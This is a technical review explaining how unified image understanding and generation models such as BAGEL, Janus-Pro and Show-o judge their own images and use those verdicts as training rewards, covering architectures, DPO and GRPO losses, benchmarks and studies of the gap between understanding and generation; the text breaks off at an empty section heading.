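# Self-critique and self-rewarding in unified image understanding and generation models

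## What is a unified image model, and how can it judge its own images?

A unified model is a neural network that both answers questions about images and generates images from text. Developers usually build separate systems for these jobs: a vision-language model, which takes in an image and outputs text, and a text-to-image model, which takes in text and outputs an image. A unified model has an understanding branch for the first job and a generation branch for the second, so a user can feed a generated image straight into the understanding branch. That branch then acts as a self-judge, which judges whether the model's own image matches its prompt. An external judge does the same job but is a separate model that shares no weights (the numbers a network learns in training) with the generator.

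Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*. They further trained BAGEL, an openly released unified model, to inspect and redraw its pictures. For the prompt "three kites", it drew four kites over a beach. Its understanding branch then processed the picture and output a description with the count of four kites and an instruction to edit the image. The image also failed GenEval, a standard test that uses separate detection software to count objects. The next two attempts failed too, one of them with only two kites, and the fourth picture passed.

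The same paper also shows a case where self-critique made the image worse. Given the prompt "four giraffes", the model drew four on its first attempt, and the image passed GenEval. The understanding branch counted only three and gave an instruction to add one. It still counted three in every later round, although the image now had five. Fan and colleagues selected both cases as examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. They do illustrate the main benefit of self-judgement, which is fixing a bad image after a correct verdict, and the main risk, which is spoiling a good one after a wrong verdict.

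### Three designs, and the weights they share

Unified models differ in how much of the network their understanding and generation branches share. If the judge uses the same weights as the generator, training the generator also changes the judge.

One family of designs turns images into discrete tokens. Language models process text as tokens, which are small units from a fixed vocabulary. Similarly, an image tokenizer divides a picture into a grid and replaces each cell with an entry from a learned codebook. Xie, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Show-o*, put text and image tokens into a single vocabulary and trained one transformer (the standard language-model architecture) to predict both. Show-o generates text one token at a time. To generate an image, it starts with a grid of blanks and fills them in over several passes, which takes about a twentieth of the steps needed to generate it token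 by token.

In *Janus-Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the shared transformer but encoded images separately for understanding and generation, arguing that the two tasks need different information from an image. For understanding, the SigLIP encoder extracts features that capture the meaning of the scene. For generation, a tokenizer with a codebook of 16,384 entries shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16, so an image of 384 by 384 pixels becomes 576 tokens. Small adaptors convert both kinds of input for the shared language model, and a separate output head predicts the image tokens.

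Janus-Pro and Show-o each use the same transformer to generate images and to judge them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, compared which components to update when training these models on their own images, and found that updating the shared language model alone brought substantial gains. Those weights also produce the model's verdicts, so the model has a shared judge that changes along with the generator. This could make its verdicts more or less accurate.

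In a second design, a language model processes the prompt and passes its internal features to a separate diffusion or flow decoder, which turns random noise into an image step by step. *BLIP3-o* (2025) introduced a family of fully open models that work this way. InternVL-U, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, has a similar design, which *G²TR* (2026) describes as a vision-language backbone with a specialised image-generation head. A developer can freeze the language model, meaning that its weights stay fixed, and train only the decoder, as Jin, Niu and colleagues did with BLIP3-o in *SRUM* (2025). The language model then serves as a frozen judge, which processes the same picture and question with the same weights however the generator changes. The drawback of the separation is that everything the language model has computed must reach the decoder through a narrow channel. *Emerging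 Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), which introduced BAGEL, warns of substantial information loss there, especially with long inputs.

BAGEL sits between the two. It contains two transformer "experts", one for understanding and one for generation, which *Uni-cot* (2025) describes as having the same architecture but different parameters. Each has its own image encoder, but at every layer all tokens attend to one another across both experts, so the generation expert can use what the understanding expert has computed about the prompt. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, with 7 billion active at a time.

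In this architecture, whether the judge changes depends on the training recipe. Fan and colleagues updated both experts in all 28 layers. Jin and colleagues had the understanding branch score a batch of pictures, stored the scores, and then trained the generation side, so no update could alter a score already given. Even under that recipe, BAGEL's results on understanding tests changed slightly, for instance from 55.3 to 55.2 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, and from 69.3 to 70.0 on MMVP, which tests fine visual distinctions. Either evaluation noise explains these shifts or training changed some weights on the understanding path.

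The separation can also come from weights added to a frozen model. In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) froze the whole backbone of BAGEL, BLIP3-o and a third model, and attached three small sets of extra weights, known as LoRA adapters: one for posing questions, one for answering them and judging pictures, and one for drawing. Training the drawing adapter does not alter the judging adapter, which changes only through its own training.

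### Three uses of self-judgement

The least invasive use of the model's judgment is to have its understanding branch pick the best of several pictures it has drawn for one prompt. Fan and colleagues tried this with a version of BAGEL whose generator they had already improved by reinforcement learning. It scored 76 out of 100 on GenEval with one picture per prompt, and 80 when the original BAGEL's understanding branch picked one of four. The researchers had shuffled the order of the candidates, so a selector that responded only to the pictures should have picked each of the four positions about equally often. Instead, it picked the first or third in 465 of 553 cases. Selection also can't help when every candidate is bad. When the unmodified BAGEL drew four independent pictures per prompt, all four failed on 62 of the 553 prompts.

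The model can also use its judgement as a self-reward, a training signal for generation computed from its own outputs. Han and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether the image describes the prompt. Jin and colleagues asked for scores between −1 and 1, for the whole layout and for individual regions. Choosing between images takes extra computation at every request, whereas training takes it once and produces a model that draws better at the first attempt. Mistakes do more harm in training, however. A wrong choice gives one user a wrong picture, but if the model approves an image that does not match its prompt during training (a false accept), the generator learns to imitate that image.

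The kites illustrate the remaining use, criticising and redrawing, which the literature calls reflection. The critique must identify what to change, so a yes or no is not enough. *Understanding-in-Generation* (2025) gives a typical procedure. The model is instructed to break the prompt into parts, such as the main subject, setting, colours and mood, and look for each one in the picture. It then writes an editing instruction to fix what is missing or wrong, and the generation branch uses it to make a revised image. When Fan and colleagues put the unmodified BAGEL through three such rounds, its GenEval score rose from 71 to 77. The loop fixed 27.6% of the pictures that were initially wrong and broke 3.6% of those that were initially right.

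The idea of self-reward came from text-only models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a language model grade its own answers and trained it on the resulting preferences over several rounds. Multimodal versions soon followed. Thawkar and colleagues report that ILLUME built self-assessment into the training of a unified model, and that SILMM used a model's feedback on its own pictures to improve images of several objects and attributes. HermesFlow was less self-contained because, as Han and colleagues note, it combined self-critique with an external language model and external question-answering models.

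### How a judgement reaches the weights

Flow matching is the method by which BAGEL and many other current generators learn to draw. Take a training image $x_0$ (in practice a compressed version of it) and a sample of random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them in proportion $t$, so that $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1 the picture dissolves into noise along a straight line, and the velocity along that line is $\epsilon - x_0$. The network sees only the mixture, the value of $t$ and the prompt $y$, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error

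$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, y) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predicted velocities backwards in small steps. Fan and colleagues used 50 steps. *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025) describes BAGEL's training as combining a loss on these velocities for images with the usual next-token loss for text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen examples, which in a self-judging loop are the model's own pictures. Han and colleagues generated several candidates for each prompt, kept those that the understanding branch accepted, and trained the generation branch on the accepted pictures and their prompts. A model with discrete tokens learns to make the accepted tokens more probable, while a flow model learns to reduce the squared error above on the accepted images. This form of SFT does not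 use the rejected pictures for training.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the rejects as well. Each training item holds a prompt $y$, a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$. For either picture $x$, let $r(x)$ measure how much more probable training has made it:

$$r(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x|y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x|y).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x_w) - r(x_l)\,]\big).$$

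Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy. The loss falls when the preferred picture gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO uses only the ranking, so a judge with badly calibrated scores can still produce useful pairs if it ranks the pictures correctly.

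GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a reward $R_i$, and the training compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

Training makes an output with a positive advantage $A_i$ more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable. If one image out of four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. If the judge accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, which is a practical problem when a lenient self-judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. When rewards are nearly tied, dividing by their tiny spread inflates differences that may be noise. Fan and colleagues guard against this by never dividing by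 less than 0.1 and by clipping the advantage to between −1 and 1. (Their reward came from external detectors rather than the model itself, but the arithmetic is the same.) A flow model needs one further change because its ordinary sampler is deterministic and assigns no probability to a step. Variants such as Flow-GRPO add noise to the steps so that some become more likely than others.

### What the benchmarks measure

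Four tests recur in this literature. All four mainly measure whether a picture matches its prompt and give little or no weight to its beauty.

| Benchmark | What the prompts test | Usual scorer |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and which colour belongs to which object | An object detector, with an image-text matching model for colours |
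| DPG-Bench | 1,065 long, dense descriptions with many entities, attributes and relations | A visual question-answering model, which answers set questions about each picture |
| T2I-CompBench | Combinations of colour, shape, texture and spatial relations, plus complex scenes; the enlarged T2I-CompBench++ has eight categories | Different specialised models by category, among them a question-answering model and an object detector |
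| WISE | 1,000 prompts that need world knowledge, such as "Most representative craft of Thailand" | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model |

An overall score can hide large differences between skills. Janus-Pro's larger version scores 0.80 on GenEval, an average that includes 0.99 on single objects and 0.59 on counting. The choice of scorer matters at least as much. When Jin and colleagues graded BAGEL's T2I-CompBench images of complex scenes, the model received 83.32 from Qwen2.5-VL, a large vision-language model, and 43.10 from the conventional scorers. Prompt wording and image size also affect scores. BAGEL's developers report 0.82 on GenEval, while Fan and colleagues measured 0.71 for the same model with smaller images and prompts phrased as instructions. A five-point gain within one paper can therefore be informative even when a ten-point gap between two papers is not.

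## Do these models understand images better than they generate them?

Self-reward depends on the understanding branch being able to detect the generation branch's mistakes. If a model understood images no better than it generated them, its judgements would add little to its training. In most published tests, models understand images better than they generate them, especially when the task requires factual knowledge or reasoning. These tests are weaker evidence that a model can recognise when one of its own images doesn't match the prompt, which is the ability self-reward needs, because a model could answer questions about photographs well and still approve its own bad images.

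### How often models reject their own images

Han and colleagues tested this ability most directly, with their yes-or-no question about whether a picture describes its prompt. Their non-unification score is the share of a model's own pictures for which its understanding branch answers no:

$$\text{Non-unification score} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{I}\big[\pi_\theta^{\text{und}}(x, q(y)) = 0\big]$$

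Here $y$ is the prompt, $x$ is the picture and $q(y)$ is the question about it. The understanding branch $\pi_\theta^{\text{und}}$ outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ counts the no answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pictures, so the score would be zero if the branch answered yes for every picture.

The study covered Show-o, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and BLIP3-o, along with EMU3 and VILA-U, two models that turn images into discrete tokens. Most models can both draw a cat and recognise one, so very easy prompts can hide a gap between generation and understanding. The study therefore used nine subtasks at three levels of difficulty. The easy prompts came from GenEval and named one or two objects, sometimes with colours. The medium ones came from T2I-CompBench++ and covered textures, spatial relations and complex scenes. The hard ones came from Science-T2I, where the right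 picture depends on an unstated fact of physics, chemistry or biology. For example, a prompt for a block of ice at sixty degrees Celsius calls for melting ice. Rejections tended to increase with difficulty, and the highest score was VILA-U's 58.47%.

A model may reject a picture because the picture is bad or because the model misjudged it. To tell which, Han and colleagues gave the rejected pictures to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger vision-language model. On most subtasks, Qwen agreed with more than half of a model's rejections, and on some it agreed with all of them. But in biology, it agreed with almost none of the rejections by Janus-Pro and VILA-U. The researchers also had people check the rejections. The agreement rates from people and from Qwen differed by an average of 1 percentage point on easy tasks, 8 on medium tasks and 20 on hard tasks, so Qwen's judgments are less reliable on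 the hard ones.

Han and colleagues concluded that weak generation causes most of the rejections. However, 50% agreement is a low threshold, because if half of a model's pictures were bad, a judge that rejected pictures at random would be right about half of its rejections. Agreement close to 100% is good evidence that the judge can detect the fault, but agreement of 55% on a subtask where most pictures are bad is hardly evidence.

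### Correct rejections and false accepts

The agreement figure covers only rejected pictures, so it measures correct rejections but not false accepts, where the judge approves a bad picture. Suppose a model draws 100 pictures, 50 of them bad, and its judge rejects only 10, all of them bad. Agreement on rejections is 100%, but 40 of the 90 accepted pictures are bad, and a method that trains on accepted pictures would teach the model to reproduce the bad ones too.

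Show-o nearly fits this pattern. The table compares Show-o and Janus-Pro on their T2I-CompBench++ scores and the share of its own images that each model rejected.

| Prompt category | Show-o score | Show-o rejected | Janus-Pro score | Janus-Pro rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 72.50 | 0.00% | 53.22 | 27.33% |
| Texture | 66.80 | 0.33% | 38.63 | 43.33% |
| Shape | 52.72 | 0.67% | 33.49 | 43.00% |
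| Spatial relations | 39.31 | 4.67% | 16.81 | 31.00% |
| Complex scenes | 35.17 | 0.00% | 37.73 | 10.33% |
| Non-spatial relations | 31.43 | 0.00% | 31.40 | 2.33% |

These scores are not percentages of correct pictures. Every model Han and colleagues list scores between 29 and 32 on non-spatial relations, so Show-o's 31.43 doesn't mean that two thirds of its pictures are wrong. Still, Show-o's judge approved more than 95% of pictures in a category where Show-o scored only 39. Complex scenes offer a fairer comparison because Janus-Pro and Show-o score about the same there. Janus-Pro rejected a tenth of its pictures and Show-o rejected none, which suggests that Show-o has a more lenient judge rather than better pictures.

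Janus-Pro is a stricter judge, but it also approves some bad pictures. When Han and colleagues later trained the model on its own pictures, about 80% of the improvement in its judgments came from rejecting bad pictures it had previously approved.

### The same question, answered in words or in a picture

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the branches on the same piece of knowledge, without using the model to judge its own work. Its benchmark, GapEval, has 646 questions that a model can answer either in text or with a picture. In a counting question, for example, the model receives a picture of three ducks and two birds and is told to swap the quantities. It then has to write "two ducks and three birds" or draw them. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, marked the answers against reference answers,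 and its marks matched those of human annotators on 92% of a 200-item sample.

The paper mentions nine unified models in its text but lists eleven in its results. The table shows five of them, including two commercial models from 2025, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers in text, then the percentage in pictures.

| Model | World knowledge | Counting | Instruction following | Reasoning |
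|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 / 58.5 | 17.0 / 8.4 | 59.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 5.4 |
| Show-o2 | 86.3 / 55.8 | 16.2 / 15.2 | 70.2 / 33.0 | 22.4 / 3.6 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2 / 35.5 | 9.3 / 3.5 | 9.6 / 55.6 | 17.2 / 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 / 62.6 | 19.0 / 1.0 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 61.3 / 30.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 / 68.0 | 25.0 / 10.0 | 95.7 / 90.4 | 73.0 / 56.1 |

All eleven models did better when answering in text than in pictures on world knowledge and reasoning. Results were less uniform on instruction following, which tests edits to a supplied picture, and BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Gemini did better in pictures. BAGEL answered 46.4% of these questions correctly in both forms, 29.4% only in a picture, and 12.8% only in text. So a developer cannot assume that the understanding branch is better for every kind of prompt.

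Wang, Chen and colleagues also compute a single gap score from 0 to 100. They fit a statistical model in which the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(\theta - \beta)$, the logistic function of the model's ability $\theta$ minus the task's difficulty $\beta$. Including difficulty is meant to avoid penalizing a model for failing at a hard task. By this measure GPT-Image-1 has the smallest overall gap, at 50.6, and OmniGen2 the largest, at 89.5. The score is harder to interpret than the accuracy figures. For example, EMU3.5, a successor to EMU3, has a gap score of 93 for counting even though it answered 3% of the counting questions correctly in text and none in pictures.

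*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) made a similar comparison using 300 real animals, plants and places. BAGEL correctly answered 93.7% of questions about photographs of these, and Janus-Pro, the weakest unified model on this test, answered 87.4%. To test generation, the researchers gave the models prompts that described each entity without naming it, then measured how closely the generated images resembled reference photographs, using features from the vision network DINOv3. BAGEL's average similarity score was 0.295, Janus-Pro's was 0.211 and GPT-Image-1's was 0.689.

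The two sets of figures are on different scales and can't be subtracted, because a similarity of 0.295 does not mean that 29.5% of the pictures are right. Li and colleagues also ran a comparison on one scale. Each model drew an entity from its name ("a photo of" followed by the name) and from a description. Every model scored markedly lower with the description, so part of the problem is working out which entity is described, rather than drawing it once it is named.

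### Knowledge that does not reach the picture

Researchers can't be sure which real animals and landmarks were in a model's training data, or whether the model memorised pictures of them. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing people. In a test environment called UniSandbox, they fine-tuned each model's understanding module on fictional profiles, such as that of Kaelorix, a blond boy whose favourite fruit is the strawberry. After checking in text that the module had learned the facts, they prompted the model to draw, for example, Kaelorix's favourite fruit. A vision-language model captioned the picture, then compared the caption with the right answer without being given the picture again.

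The models rarely used the new knowledge when generating images. BLIP3-o succeeded in 16% of cases, Qwen-Image in 8%, BAGEL in 6% and Janus-Pro in 4%. When BAGEL first wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought), its success rate rose to 44%. Most of that gain came from prompts that gave the name and asked for an attribute, where the rate rose from 10% to 63%. When the prompt gave the attributes and asked for the person, the rate rose only from 0% to 15%. Niu and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse" in language models, which often learn that A is B without being able to infer that B is A.

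They found the same pattern with reasoning. One set of prompts required a small calculation, such as drawing as many erasers as 3 − 2. Another set up an arbitrary code, in which the letter A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and asked for the animal that A represents. To rule out lucky guesses, the test paired prompts that had different answers under the same code and required a model to get both right. BAGEL averaged 3% across the two sets when it drew directly and 51% with chain of thought. The understanding branch could evidently solve many of these problems, but the model usually didn't draw the correct answer unless it put the solution into words first.

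Wang, Chen and colleagues overwrote facts in Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL by fine-tuning them on false labels, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. They trained one task at a time, either understanding or generation. Training on understanding changed the models' answers but left their pictures nearly unchanged, and training on generation did the reverse. Show-o is the most informative of the three because it uses the same transformer for both tasks. Even in Show-o, changes learned through one task mostly didn't appear in the other, so sharing weights doesn't guarantee that both tasks draw on the same knowledge.

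This separation between understanding and generation is partly an advantage for self-reward. If the judge can infer that a picture should contain a strawberry, and can recognise one, it can mark a picture without one as wrong even though the generator did not use that inference. Developers who train a model on its own judgments are trying to exploit this difference.

### Why the gap arises

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is a narrow interface between the branches, which BAGEL's developers also warned about. A model that compresses its reasoning into a few tokens for the image generator may lose fine constraints.

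The UniSandbox results don't fit this explanation well. BLIP3-o has such an interface, a set of learned query tokens that extract information from the language model, and it transferred more new knowledge than BAGEL did. Niu and colleagues decoded the internal states at successive queries while BLIP3-o processed the prompt about Kaelorix's fruit. Words for his other attributes, such as "kid" and "male", became probable at the middle queries, and "strawberries" peaked at the last one. The queries may give the model extra steps to look up the answer. The four models also differ in size and training data, so BLIP3-o's lead of 16% to 6% doesn't establish which interface is better, but it does show that widening the channel is not enough.

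Another possibility is that the model has the knowledge but does not use it when generating images. This fits the large gains from chain of thought, since writing out the answer turns a hard prompt into a plain description. It also fits the finding that models draw an entity better from its name than from a description. However, retrieving the answer does not always solve the problem. Given an indirect description of the words "I Have a Dream", BAGEL identified them in its written reasoning and included them in an expanded prompt, but its picture lacked them. When Li and colleagues gave the model only the expanded prompt, the words appeared. In this case, the model had found the answer but failed to carry it from its reasoning into the picture. Across their text prompts, chain of thought lowered BAGEL's score from 0.163 to 0.120, although it raised the score on numerical puzzles from about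 0.06 to 0.25.

The remaining explanation is that training data give models little practice in turning an abstract instruction into a plan. Models mostly learn from finished captions paired with finished pictures, and rarely see a sequence from a reasoning step to a draft picture to a better one. Li and colleagues do not test this idea, and an experiment by Niu and colleagues suggests that such sequences are not always necessary. They had BAGEL solve arithmetic prompts with chain of thought, kept the pictures that passed a check by its own understanding branch, and deleted the reasoning, so the training pairs contained no intermediate steps. After fine-tuning on 5,000 such samples at the easiest level, BAGEL's success rate without chain of thought rose from 7% to 29% at that level. The same method failed on the harder symbolic codes unless the researchers started with easy examples and moved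 on to harder ones.

Another reason for the gap is that drawing an image demands more than answering a question. A model can answer "a rice cooker" in text, but to draw one it must also produce a shape, a surface and a setting. In the overwriting experiment, Show-o's understanding accuracy levelled off at around 0.8 after a few thousand training steps, while its image generation took far longer to approach that level. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to understanding tasks being simpler and more directly supervised. If they are right, some gap would remain even in a model with a perfect interface.

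### Models that misread what they can draw

An older argument runs in the opposite direction. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models can produce work that they do not understand, because their training rewards them for reproducing expert output. The claim is relative to people. It predicts that a person who could generate as well as the model would understand the results considerably better than the model does. Formally, if $g$ measures generation and $u$ measures understanding on a task $t$,

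$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. The evidence on images came from separate systems, because the strongest generators and the strongest readers of 2023 were different models. Midjourney drew the pictures, and models such as OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 matched them to prompts or answered questions about them. They did worse than people. Even so, accuracy at generating the right picture was lower than accuracy at picking it out, so the results are compatible with understanding being ahead in absolute terms. They show weak understanding by human standards rather than generation that outruns it.

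In that study, OpenCLIP always chose the correct option when the wrong ones were obviously unrelated, but only about 69% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People were accurate in both conditions. A model that judges its own images nearly always faces the harder condition, because every image is an attempt at the prompt and may have only one object or colour wrong.

More recent work finds the mismatch inside single models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) broke 2,000 photographs down into more than 31,000 facts about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For each photograph, they wrote one prompt containing all the facts and a separate question about each fact, so that they could compare what a model drew with what it answered, fact by fact. In one example, OmniGen drew attribute details that it failed to recognise. In another, BAGEL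 understood a spatial viewpoint that it failed to draw. Across eight open models and some commercial ones, a high score in generation or understanding only weakly predicted agreement between the two.

The questions in that benchmark are about the original photographs, so they do not measure how well the model judges its own pictures. Self-reward also works best when the understanding and generation branches make different errors, so agreement between them is not always desirable. For example, a model that consistently confused two textures could draw the wrong one and then approve it, and its two branches would agree perfectly.

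*UniCorn* (2026) comes closer to a closed loop with a benchmark called UniCycle, which has 2,968 questions about what a picture should contain and scores a model's answers against the prompt. BAGEL scored 58.2, Show-o2 52.5 and Janus-Pro 25.8. A low score does not show whether generation or understanding failed, because a wrong answer may describe a bad picture accurately or a good picture wrongly.

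There is even less evidence on particular skills. Models seem to count poorly both when interpreting images and when generating them. Unified models answered between 3% and 25% of GapEval's counting questions correctly in text, compared with 17% to 30% for models built only for understanding. Each question requires two counts and a swap, so these figures understate how well a model can check a simple prompt such as "four giraffes". BAGEL scored 17% in text and 8.4% in generated images, so a judge can be twice as accurate as its generator and still be wrong most of the time. On relations and attributes, Wang, Zekas and colleagues found especially large discrepancies between what models drew and what they answered, which is consistent with Show-o approving nearly all of its own spatial layouts.

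GIR-Bench tests how well models draw text inside pictures, but not how well they read it. Text-recognition software scored BAGEL at 0.163 and GPT-Image-1 at 0.813. Li and colleagues chose such specialised tools because general vision-language models make mistakes as judges. In one of their examples, such a model accepted a picture of Delhi's Lotus Temple despite clear errors in its structure. In another, a model failed to reward a picture with exactly the right pens and pencils.

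## How do a model's verdicts on its own images become training rewards?

The simplest method turns each verdict into a decision to keep or discard an image. Han and colleagues applied it to Janus-Pro and Show-o, using about 6,000 prompts from T2I-CompBench++. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. The generation branch draws ten candidate images.
2. The understanding branch receives each image with the question of whether it describes the prompt. It must answer with a score of 1 if the image does, and 0 if it does not fully do so.
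3. The image with the highest predicted probability of a 1 becomes the chosen image, and the one with the highest predicted probability of a 0 becomes the rejected image. If the model accepts none of the ten, the prompt goes into a discard pool, which a variant of the method revisits later in training.
4. The chosen image becomes an example for SFT, and the chosen and rejected images together become a pair for DPO.

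Because the choice rests on probabilities rather than verdicts, even a judge that accepts all ten images can still rank them.

The resulting training sets were small. Show-o's had 226 examples, and Han and colleagues give two different sizes for Janus-Pro's, 1,326 and 2,265. Show-o's total is surprisingly low because its judge rejected only about 1% of its images in tests, so almost every prompt should have had an accepted image. The researchers may have used only prompts with both an accepted and a rejected image, since DPO requires both. In that case, a stricter judge would produce more training data. They also found that the categories with the most rejections contributed the most training examples, which fits this explanation. Categories with higher initial rejection rates also tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.53.

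DPO's loss can fall even while the chosen image becomes less probable, as long as the rejected image's probability falls by a larger factor. To counter this, Han and colleagues followed a common practice and added an imitation term for the chosen image, with a weight of 0.1.

### What one round of accepting and rejecting achieves

The table shows average scores before and after a single round of this training.

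| Benchmark | Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench++ (six categories) | Janus-Pro | 35.21 | 43.29 | 35.44 |
| | Show-o | 49.66 | 52.67 | 51.50 |
| GenEval | Janus-Pro | 79.36 | 79.89 | 79.20 |
| | Show-o | 70.11 | 71.40 | 71.23 |
| Science-T2I | Janus-Pro | 24.49 | 25.07 | 24.86 |
| | Show-o | 24.72 | 25.22 | 24.44 |

Only Janus-Pro's SFT result on T2I-CompBench++ is a large improvement. Nearly three quarters of the gain comes from colour, which rose from 53.22 to 73.41, and texture, which rose from 38.63 to 53.93. Complex scenes gained less than a point. Janus-Pro's judge also rejected fewer images after training, 17% instead of 26%. Because the judge is shared, it could have become more lenient, but the benchmark's scorers, which are separate models, also gave the images higher scores.

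Han and colleagues describe the DPO results as largely consistent with those of SFT. This is hard to reconcile with Janus-Pro's gains of 8.1 points from SFT and 0.2 from DPO. Both methods used the same chosen images, so the difference must come from the loss or the training settings. The DPO loss gives imitation a weight of only 0.1, which could explain the smaller gain if most of the benefit comes from imitating accepted images. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

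The training prompts came from the same benchmark as the first test, and the gains transferred only weakly to the other prompts in GenEval and Science-T2I. Show-o's overall GenEval score rose by 1.3 points, but its scores on some individual tasks changed much more. After SFT, its score for drawing two objects rose from 80.81 to 91.92, while its counting score fell from 76.25 to 61.25.

None of the experiments trains a model on a random selection of its own images, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the verdicts rather than from extra training on this kind of prompt.

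### Pairs built from many small questions

A single yes-or-no question can give the same 0 to an image with one wrong colour and to an image with nothing right. An earlier method graded images more finely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HermesFlow*, had Show-o draw several images for a prompt and answer a list of questions about each one. An image's score was the share of questions that the model answered as expected:

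$$\text{Acc}(x_j) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathbb{I}\big[R_{j,i} = A_i\big]$$

Here $q$ is the number of questions, $A_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$, and $R_{j,i}$ is the model's answer when it looks at image $x_j$. The highest-scoring image became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring image became the rejected one, provided that the best image scored above 0.6. This minimum keeps the model from learning to prefer the least bad of several failures. With too few images per prompt, the pairs were so noisy that training made Show-o worse.

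Show-o answered questions about its own images, but the questions and expected answers came from outside the model. The prompts were 5,000 captions from JourneyDB, an image dataset that also includes some of the questions. The rest came from TIFA, a tool that derives questions and answers from a caption. Show-o therefore only had to look for what a prompt required, without first working out the requirements.

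Yang and colleagues also trained the model's understanding. Show-o wrote several captions for each JourneyDB image, and BERT, an external language model, measured how similar each was to the dataset's caption. The most and least similar captions formed a second preference pair. The combined loss, called Pair-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{und}}\,\Delta_{\text{gen}}\big),$$

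where each $\Delta$ is the quantity inside the logistic function of an ordinary DPO loss, for the captions and the images respectively. A positive $\Delta$ means that training has moved the model towards the preferred item. This formula has a flaw, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the loss would also reward a model for getting both preferences backwards. The derivation in the paper's appendix starts from the sum of two DPO losses, which does not have this problem, but the step from the sum to the product is not valid.

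After one round of Pair-DPO, Show-o's GenEval score rose from a reported baseline of 0.53 to 0.68, and its DPG-Bench score rose from 67.48 to 70.19. Ordinary DPO on the image pairs alone gave 0.70 and 70.03. The caption pairs therefore did little or nothing for image generation.

Han and colleagues later tested HermesFlow and found no gain over Show-o. On T2I-CompBench++ the two models scored 49.65 and 49.66, and on GenEval HermesFlow scored 68.03 to Show-o's 70.11. HermesFlow's GenEval score is nearly the same in both papers, but the HermesFlow paper lists Show-o at 0.53, compared with 0.70 in Han and colleagues' tests. The papers may have used different releases of Show-o, in which case much of HermesFlow's reported improvement could come from a low baseline score.

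### A score for each region

Both methods choose between whole images. If an image has a well-drawn horse beside a misshapen microwave and the judge accepts it, SFT trains the model to reproduce the microwave as well. Jin and colleagues address this with SRUM, which scores parts of an image separately. They applied it mainly to BAGEL, using training prompts from T2I-CompBench.

BAGEL first generates the images with chain of thought. To divide each image into regions, Jin and colleagues use Segment Anything (SAM), an external segmentation model, to propose boxes around objects. BAGEL's understanding branch then filters the boxes by checking them against the prompt. BLIP3-o can locate objects itself, so it doesn't need SAM. Jin and colleagues argue that SAM is not an external judge because it only proposes regions and BAGEL gives all the scores. That is fair, but the method still relies on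 an external model when used with BAGEL.

Next, the understanding branch names the object in each box and gives it a local score from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality, with a reason. A score from 0.5 to 0.9 means the object is highly relevant and well drawn. Scores between −0.4 and 0.4 are neutral, and scores from −0.9 to −0.5 are for irrelevant, distracting objects or for relevant ones with severe flaws.

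The understanding branch also gives the whole image a global score for its layout. It is told to consider only how well the arrangement fits the prompt, and to give a neutral score if the prompt has no spatial content, as in "a picture of a tree". This score also starts on a scale from −1 to 1, but the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1 because they later multiply the layout and object scores. Otherwise, a bad object in a bad layout would get a positive reward, since the product of two negative scores is positive.

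This scheme handles missing objects poorly. If the prompt specifies four kites, an extra fifth can get its own box and a low score, but if the model draws only three, the missing one has no box. Only the layout score could reflect the error, and its instructions do not mention missing objects.

### What the combined loss does

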